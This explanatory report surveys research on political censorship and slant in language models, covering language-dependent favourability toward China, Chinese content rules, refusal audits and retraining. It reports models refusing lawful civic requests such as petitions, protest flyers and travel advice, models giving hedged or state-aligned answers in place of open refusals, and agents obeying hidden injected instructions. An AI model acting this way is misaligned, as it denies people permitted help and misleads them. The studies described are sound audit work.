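If state news has affected commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions, which is indistinguishable from chance.

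A second audit used more questions and had a model judge the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

Questions written by researchers can be artificial, so the fifth study used 952 real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, and the rest from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. About half of the political requests in a WildChat sample asked for finished text, such as school essays or work documents, so any slant could reach other people through what the user shares.

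These audits establish a difference between languages. They can't show where it comes from, or which of the two answers is more accurate.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden. Each country's media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with press-freedom scores from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

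Where the press was less free, the models were more likely to give the more favourable answer in the national language. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. A critical press may explain the GPT result, so the overall pattern may reflect the content of both free and controlled newspapers. The differences between languages were much smaller for questions about leaders than for those about countries and institutions.

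Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and may have more text online. A comparison of 37 countries can't separate all of these influences, so the evidence from China matters. The Llama experiment shows that state news can cause the effect, and the country comparison suggests the effect isn't limited to China.

### Other explanations

More polite or positive phrasing in some languages does not seem to explain the pattern, because it should make answers about every country more favourable. Chinese prompts did not consistently produce more favourable answers about Britain or the United States. In the 37-country study, the link with press freedom also generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, although some models gave more favourable answers about China in the languages of less free countries. It would be harder to rule out a convention of speaking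 well of one's own country in particular.

The gap could also arise because people writing in English are unusually harsh about certain governments. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30% of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese.

Post-training is a stronger alternative explanation. While learning which answers people prefer, a model might learn to assume that someone asking a question in Turkmen is in Turkmenistan and would like to hear good things about the country. It would then favour the reader's own country, as the audits found. It is less clear why this preference would grow as press freedom falls, unless people in less free countries expect more favourable answers. The Llama experiment shows that the effect can arise without any such adaptation, because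 all the copies had the same post-training, but it doesn't rule out that adaptation contributes to the effect in commercial models.

Bladon and Bent's work on post-training seems to offer little support for this rival explanation. They found that post-training usually moved models in the direction expected from the developer's home country, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so that mechanism can't easily explain why their models are more favourable to China in Chinese.

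People who write in Chinese may also think better of their government than people who write in English, or may keep their criticism to themselves. Censors remove some of the criticism that does appear. All of this would leave similar traces in the training text. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control, so their evidence is stronger for the influence of media control in general than for that of scripted news in particular. They accept that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state control best fits all of them. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state control.

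### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

A comparison within one language removes some of these doubts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A sentence can be written in either script with the same words and grammar, but a model receives different character codes. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) used this difference to test seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

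The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including words censored in China and the names of political prisoners, and 491 harmless nouns as a control. They ran each prompt ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs described mass detention and genocide when written in Traditional characters, but mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han, China's majority, when written in Simplified characters.

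Across all the answers, the results were more mixed than this example suggests.

| Difference tested | Models that differed on sensitive subjects | Those that also differed on harmless nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | All except Llama 3.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| More neutral tone in Simplified | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| More answers resembling censored text in Simplified | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 |
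| Weaker links to opinionated adjectives in Simplified | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

*Statistically significant differences between the two scripts for prompts in Chinese, from Ahmed and colleagues.*

Censorship is a less convincing explanation for models that also differed on harmless nouns. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because four of the six models that differed refused more often in Traditional characters, the script used in the places with freer speech. The strongest evidence comes from the comparison with censored text. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, from Chinese Wikipedia, and it correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles. For GPT-4o and both Gemini models, it classed more of the Simplified answers than the Traditional ones as censored,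 but only on sensitive subjects. For the two Claude models, it classed almost no Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of the Traditional ones.

Differences in grammar or translation are unlikely to explain the study's results, but cultural differences could, because people in Taiwan and on the mainland differ in culture as well as in censorship. The amount of training text in each script may also differ. The study supports the idea that models pick up the politics of the places where people use a script, but its results vary too much to rank the models by how censored they are.

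### Current models

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but Messing (2026), a co-author of the six-study paper, describes a repeat of its main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the kinder models tended to be in the national language compared with English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would mean the countries lay exactly on a straight line. This measures how closely the two are related, not how large the difference between the answers is. Every current model tested was still kinder to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

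The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Larger models usually memorise more, so this is expected and doesn't prove that developers now use more state news. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion site, adds that the researchers gave the new models an extra instruction and let them write longer answers, so the old and new rates are hard to compare exactly. In the new results, the models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

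### Approval for each language

A buyer should approve a model separately in each language if the work touches on politics, history or public institutions. A library in Toronto might test a model in English, find its answers about China balanced, then offer it to readers who write in Simplified Chinese. Those readers may get different answers even though they live in Canada. The difference hardly matters to an accountant who uses the same model to translate invoices.

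A single score for political balance, such as the 94% Anthropic reported for Claude on its own test of even-handedness (Fortune, 2026), can hide a weak result in one language. Asking in English for an answer in Chinese only partly helps. When Ahmed and colleagues tried it, most models gave fewer answers that resembled censored text, but six of the seven still gave more neutral answers in Simplified than in Traditional characters. Translating every question and answer through English would remove the visible gap, but everyone would then get whatever slant the model has in English.

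Language can affect practical advice too. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should have particular vaccine doses, without naming a country. All three models most often gave the American schedule. When the official timing in a language's home country differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local timing about 17% of the time for languages with nearly all their speakers in that country, and about 8% for languages with only 60% of their speakers there. A clinic would need to name its country in the system prompt and check the answers against the official schedule, even if the model writes the local language perfectly.

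Web search can bring state-controlled news into a model's answers after training. The American think tank FDD (2026) found that chatbots often link to state media because those sites are free, while many leading Western outlets charge readers. A buyer who plans to use search should therefore test the model with it switched on.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss a slant that is the same in both. Messing reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both English and Chinese, and ranked first of nine current models in each. The buyer therefore has to read the answers for slant as well as check whether they match.

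## Chinese models and China's content rules

State-controlled news can affect a model from any country. Chinese developers must also follow rules about what their products may generate. The rules govern services inside China, but Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, and businesses elsewhere build on them. A buyer in another country therefore needs to know which effects of the rules come with the model.

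### What Chinese law requires

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. Pan and Xu (2026) summarise the main duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining their models.

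Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a study by the Central European think tank CEIAS.

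The Measures don't specify how a company should show that its model complies. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider should keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions for the model to answer, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

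Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The second contains questions it should answer, and it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and image, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer many of these questions in terms that the testers accept.

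The rules affect both the data used to train a model and the filters around it. In the CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer Baichuan dropped questionable data sources and tightened its web-crawling standards, which changes what its later models learn. Two other companies improved the classifiers that block politically sensitive and pornographic content, which changes the service but not the model.

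### 145 political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, drawing on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers also missed the key facts completely in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%.

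One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Censorship could have caused this error, but early models often made false claims about people who rarely appeared in their training data. Pan and Xu accept that this could explain some of the errors.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary differences between the countries could explain the refusals. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so Chinese-language training text is unlikely to be the whole cause. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. If it came from weaker technology or different customers, it should have stayed about the same.

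ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. The timing is consistent with the law having increased refusals, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might explain its low refusal rate just as well. All the models in the study date from 2023 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented town

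*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) used newer models and looked more closely at what sets off a refusal. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave harsh criticism of the government online but remove posts that could help people act together. The study tested whether models' refusals follow the same pattern.

The researchers wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, covering 18 subjects such as the minimum wage, pensions and rules for online speech. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, a one-day strike or a protest, and half asked for help with something the citizen would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented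 towns, and only the place names and the name of the government changed. All the activities were peaceful and described as lawful.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

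*Share of requests in English that the models openly refused, from Liu and colleagues.*

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canadian cities, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The 24% average refusal rate for foreign settings comes largely from one model, ByteDance's Doubao, which refused 61% of those requests. DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max each refused between 11% and 13%.

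Organising mattered more than criticism. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused as follows:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or research alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Refusal rates rose by 27 percentage points when a request asked for help organising people, and by 15 points when it opposed the government. The models were more likely to refuse to organise people in support of the government than to write an article against it. A model trained only to protect the government from criticism would refuse the article more often.

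The models varied widely around this average, though. Organising raised refusals by 49 percentage points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but barely changed them for DeepSeek (−2). DeepSeek reacted mainly to the setting, refusing 90% of requests about China and 11% of those about foreign countries. Some of the effect may be general caution about organising, because the Chinese models refused to help organise events such as a charity book drive 8 points more often than similar solo tasks. With only four models, the extra effect of political organising is not statistically secure (p = 0.26 in the strictest test), though the effect of the Chinese setting is much better established.

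The models' refusals of criticism don't seem to result from misclassifying it as organising. Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Of the solo requests that criticised a government, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% as not mobilising anyone, yet they refused about a fifth of those when asked to carry them out. Doubao often refused even to classify requests to organise in China.

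Counting refusals alone would have missed most of this. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max both refused 87.9% of harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and planning coups. Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered a request they had refused once it was reworded, and that the strictest models were not the most consistent. An organisation therefore can't rely on a model's refusals as a security control.

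### From open refusal to a slanted answer

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, requests involving organising raised refusals by about as much as in English. Setting the request in China raised refusals by about 18 points, compared with 62 in English. But in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, against 2% in English, the Chinese models gave partial help, hedged heavily or steered the user towards official channels. Counting these answers as failures to help increases the effect of setting the request in China to 32 points. Human coders have not yet checked all the Chinese-language results, so these figures may change.

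This makes an audit in the buyer's second language harder than it looks. A tester who searches the answers for "I can't help with that" would find many of the English failures but miss many of the Chinese ones. Users also have less reason to look elsewhere when the model gives an answer instead of refusing.

Models that read images show a similar change over time. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese open-weight models and two Western ones, from Mistral and Meta. They used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and ran 21,708 trials in Chinese and English. Two language models judged every answer for open refusals and, separately, for wording that advanced the Chinese government's account. On a sample of 200 answers, the judges' labels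 matched the majority of three human experts 89% of the time.

Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned wording. The effect appeared in every model, including the two Western ones, so it doesn't depend on the developer being Chinese. The Chinese models used such wording more often than the Western ones, by a factor of 1.6 or 3.2 depending on the judge. State-aligned wording was most common, at 36.5% of answers, when the researchers showed no picture and asked the model to introduce a named subject. Much of the slant therefore seems to come from what the models have learned about the subject, and little from difficulty reading the picture.

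Across four generations of Qwen's image models, open refusals fell while state-aligned wording rose. The generations differ in size and, in the latest case, in design, so the trend could have several causes. One may be the Chinese testing standard, because a developer that must keep refusals on ordinary questions about China below 5% has a reason to train its model to answer in approved terms. Nobody has tested this explanation, and developers' general push to make models more helpful could also have reduced refusals. Either way, a falling refusal rate is poor evidence that a newer model is less restricted.

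### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also examined more than refusals. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", but some of its later results favour Chinese models.

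In December 2025, CAISI published results from testing Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Kimi's English score alone doesn't show that it is safe for all work in English. Liu and colleagues found that a later version, Kimi K2.6, refused 85% of English requests for help with civic activity in China. The two results are compatible because CAISI measured what a model says in reply to questions, while Liu and colleagues measured what it will help with. A newspaper library may care more about CAISI's results, and a campaign group may care more about those of Liu and colleagues.

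CAISI evaluated the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and the capabilities and security of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, but it tested neither model for political content. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, did not cover political content either. CAISI's political scores are therefore for models that their developers have since replaced.

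### How much of this the law explains

Chinese and American models differ in their training text, design, developers' choices and intended customers, as well as in the law that applies to them. Comparing models by country can't separate the effects of these differences. Pan and Xu say so, as do Liu and colleagues, and neither study claims to have measured the law's effect.

The law probably explains part of the pattern. It prohibits the kinds of content that the models avoid, and the CAC has described companies changing their data and filters to comply. General caution alone would not explain the pattern, because the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment answered most of the same requests when the setting was foreign.

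But American models also refused more often when the setting was China, at 23% compared with almost zero elsewhere, which Chinese law can't directly explain. They may have learned to avoid helping with activities that could get the user arrested, or to associate China with sensitive subjects in their training text. Censored text could affect Chinese models in the same way, without any developer writing a rule. Sensitivity to domestic politics isn't unique to China either. Noels and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages, and found that refusals and omissions mostly suited each provider's domestic audience.

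To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differed only in whether the developer had prepared them for Chinese registration. Chinese developers could run that comparison, but no outsider has published one.

### What a downloaded copy keeps

Chinese chat services can block material when the user sends a question, while the answer appears, and when the service searches the web. The programming interface can also block material. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's interface with 646 sensitive topics in Chinese, and some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A company avoids these blocks if it downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers.

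Restrictions that a model learned in training remain in a privately run copy, as Naseh and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government's positions. The model's weights produce this pattern, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.

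Downloading a model removes the blocks that are easy to notice, such as an error message or an answer that vanishes from the screen. The downloaded copy may still give fluent answers that leave something out, so it can look freer than the official app and yet be slanted.

Published results for a provider's hosted service may not apply to a downloaded copy of the model, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's filters as refusals, so a downloaded copy might refuse less often than they reported. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warned that the developer's interface might give different results.

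Some buyers don't know they are using a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. A buyer can ask its supplier to name the base model in the contract.

### Retraining the restrictions away

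Open weights also let other companies try to remove the censorship that remains in a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Its staff identified about 300 subjects they believed the Chinese government censors, collected about 40,000 questions on them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. On Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 examples, the model answered questions that the original had avoided, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed.

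Perplexity's results are good evidence that post-training can remove many refusals without damaging a model's other abilities, but weaker evidence that the model has no slant left. Perplexity chose the subjects, the answers and the test, so a restriction that its staff hadn't thought of could remain in the model without showing up in the test. Training on censored subjects also doesn't remove what a model learned from years of Chinese news about ordinary subjects, such as economic policy.

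In an independent study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, rarely refused in line with the Party's positions at full precision. Those refusals returned in a quantised copy, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Many organisations quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so anyone who buys a retrained model should test it after quantising it.

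Restrictions can also disappear without any attempt to remove them. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a test by the company CTGT. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while a model that another developer had trained on its outputs described "internment-type facilities". This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that small models pick up a larger model's opinions even from unrelated text. The result may depend on which outputs the developer uses and what the smaller model had already learned, but one question put to one pair of models isn't enough to tell.

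### The case for using these models

House committees want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models. But after a seven-month investigation, they concluded in their report that businesses adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) puts Qwen's downloads at more than three billion.

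CAISI's measurements support much of this. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI (2026) compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, so a buyer should check current prices for its own tasks.

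Open weights have advantages besides price. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer. A company can keep using the version it tested, whereas the provider of a closed model may withdraw a version. Developers can also add languages, as the makers of regional models built on Qwen have done. A model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings may never matter if it is used to sort invoices, extract dates from contracts or write code for a warehouse.

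Licence terms for Chinese models may become more restrictive. The House committees report that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep its copy, but it might not get the next version on the same terms.

### Effects outside the censored subjects

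Even a buyer whose work seems unrelated to politics cannot always tell in advance what a model will treat as political. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. A travel company testing for political censorship would probably not have included that question. Liu and colleagues' experiment covered subjects such as pensions and benefits for gig workers, which are everyday business for a trade union or an advice charity.

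China's official positions can also appear in answers about other countries. On sensitive topics, CEIAS found these positions in about one in three of Kimi's answers and one in four of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's newest model was also the most favourable to China in the repeat of the state-media study. These results matter to a foreign ministry or a news agency even if it never asks a model about China's internal politics.

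The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, used a benchmark to test models' foreign policy advice by presenting them with international crises and having them choose among responses that range from restraint to the use of force. In 2025 CSIS reported that DeepSeek tended to recommend escalation, especially when advising Western countries such as the United States and Britain. A ministry that used DeepSeek to draft policy options could get more aggressive ones without seeing anything that looked like propaganda.

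It is less clear that this comes from the model's Chinese origin. In an earlier round of the same benchmark, Qwen2 72B was among the more escalatory models, but so were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Chinese and American models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These results give an organisation a reason to test any model it wants to use for this work by changing the country in each scenario and comparing the advice.

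Models also differ in security, which has nothing to do with censored subjects. In 2025 CAISI tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026, when none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. Two Chinese models released about a year apart can evidently differ more in security than their shared origin would suggest, so a company that plans to let an agent read its email should test the particular model for hijacking.

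## Refusals to criticise some governments but not others

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models also refused more often when a request was set in China, so refusals to help people criticise a government aren't limited to Chinese models. The Oversight Board covered more governments in its study of protest flyers, and tested whether models refuse more often when the country being criticised punishes criticism.

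### What the Board asked for

The Oversight Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each country it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution such as China's Communist Party, and the government as a whole.

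The Board made seven requests about each target. Two asked for criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. In March 2026 the Board sent every request five times to each of ten models from six companies, using an Australian internet address. Technical failures left 13,524 answers out of a possible 14,000.

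Experts labelled 1,090 answers by hand, using a separate definition of refusal for each request. A limerick with nothing negative about its target counted as a refusal, and so did an opinion that weighed both sides about equally without choosing yes or no. The team then tuned seven classifiers to match these labels and ran them on the full set. The classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 other answers, missing five refusals and wrongly reporting five. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to have produced a large gap between countries.

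To test for significance, the Board fitted a regression that can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bR + m + c + t,

where p is the probability of a refusal and R is 1 for a restrictive country and 0 for a permissive one. The terms m, c and t allow for some models, countries and targets drawing more refusals than others. A positive b means that restrictive countries draw more refusals after those allowances.

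### The size of the gap

The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. The estimated odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries (b = 2.16). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.2, because they pool models that rarely refuse anything with models that refuse often. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.6 estimate runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

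The country made no significant difference to refusals of the other requests. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and declined the violent requests more than 90% of the time for both.

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
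| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

*Share of requests for flyers and limericks that eight of the ten models refused, from the Oversight Board.*

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive countries and around 45% of the rest. A buyer therefore learns little from the 34% average. Three of the models in the table showed almost no gap between the two groups of countries, though one of them still refused nearly a quarter of all requests.

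Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models refuse requests to organise people more often than requests only to write criticism.

Refusals were most common for China (45%) and Thailand (43%), and much rarer for the United States (9%) and Britain (8%), according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. Taiwan had the fifth-highest rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones, although people there can criticise their government freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Taiwan's speech law can't explain this gap. The model may treat anything close to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive.

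### Refusals that cited another country's law

Three models refused requests made from Australia for flyers against foreign leaders or governments. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write one against the king of Thailand because it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to write one against the Saudi government, partly because it might break Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write one against Xi Jinping and noted that such material could be illegal in some places, including China.

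In other refusals, a model cited a general rule that it did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and in one refusal said it did not make such flyers about "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The wording of the request helps explain the legal refusals. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country, and didn't give the user's location. Models don't normally receive a user's internet address, so they probably had no sign that the user was Australian. A model given the prompt about Thailand could reasonably have assumed that someone would hand out the flyer there, where Thai law applies.

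The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because no prompt described a protest in Brisbane. The limerick request comes closer to a test, since it mentioned no protest and no place where anyone would read the poem.

### Opinions about supporting and protesting

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting a government in a permissive country than in a restrictive one (p = 0.03). They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a government in a restrictive country (p = 0.02). Their ratings of whether a leader had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

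These results look contradictory, even within a single model. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually citing human rights in its reasoning, yet it often advised against protesting. The danger to protesters seems to explain much of this. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive countries. The Board's statistics count advice against protesting as favourable to the government, but someone who detests a government could give the same advice if it imprisons protesters.

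A few models produced most of the differences, because models that seldom gave opinions contributed few answers. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of the gap on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models for most of the gap on protest. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured China's authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84% of its opinions about China but in only 2% of those about Turkey, so a general tendency to favour governments that restrict speech does not fully explain its answers about China.

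### Why the models refuse

One possible cause is the training text. English-language news about Thailand's king and protest leaflets may well be about arrests, so a model could learn to connect the two subjects with crime. The Board suggests that weak associations like this might explain some of the less consistent differences, while post-training explains the more consistent ones.

Safety training could produce the same refusals, even if the developer never considered the countries involved. Developers train models not to help with things that could get people hurt, and a flyer against the Saudi crown prince could get its author jailed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to criticise the Thai king and Xi, its responses referred to putting people at risk.

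A developer might also have written a deliberate rule, either to avoid legal trouble or because a government asked for one. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* notes that companies choose differently how their models should answer political questions, with Anthropic aiming for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity. Such choices could explain why some models avoid opinions about every government, but not why a model would protect the Thai king and not the British one. Google's results also count against a company-wide rule, since Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its laws against insults.

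Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board who helped lead the study, acknowledges in *An Export We Don't Want* that the Board doesn't know exactly why the models behave this way, and adds that poor checks by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. The difference between Google's two models makes that explanation plausible, but one of them could still have a deliberate rule.

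An outside test can't show which of these causes is responsible, because they can all produce the same refusal. If the Board moved the protest to Brisbane and the refusals stopped, that would show that the location matters, but not whether the model learned the distinction from newspapers, safety examples or a written rule.

Researchers can learn more when they can compare the same model before and after post-training, as Bladon and Bent did. Only the developers of Claude and Gemini can run that comparison on those models, and they could also search their training examples and instructions for anything about Thailand.

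### Limits of the study and reactions to it

The main result comes from two requests in English, each worded only one way. The sample of ten countries is also small, and the restrictive countries differ from the others in more than their speech laws. For instance, three of them are monarchies, and people write less in English about Cambodia than about Britain.

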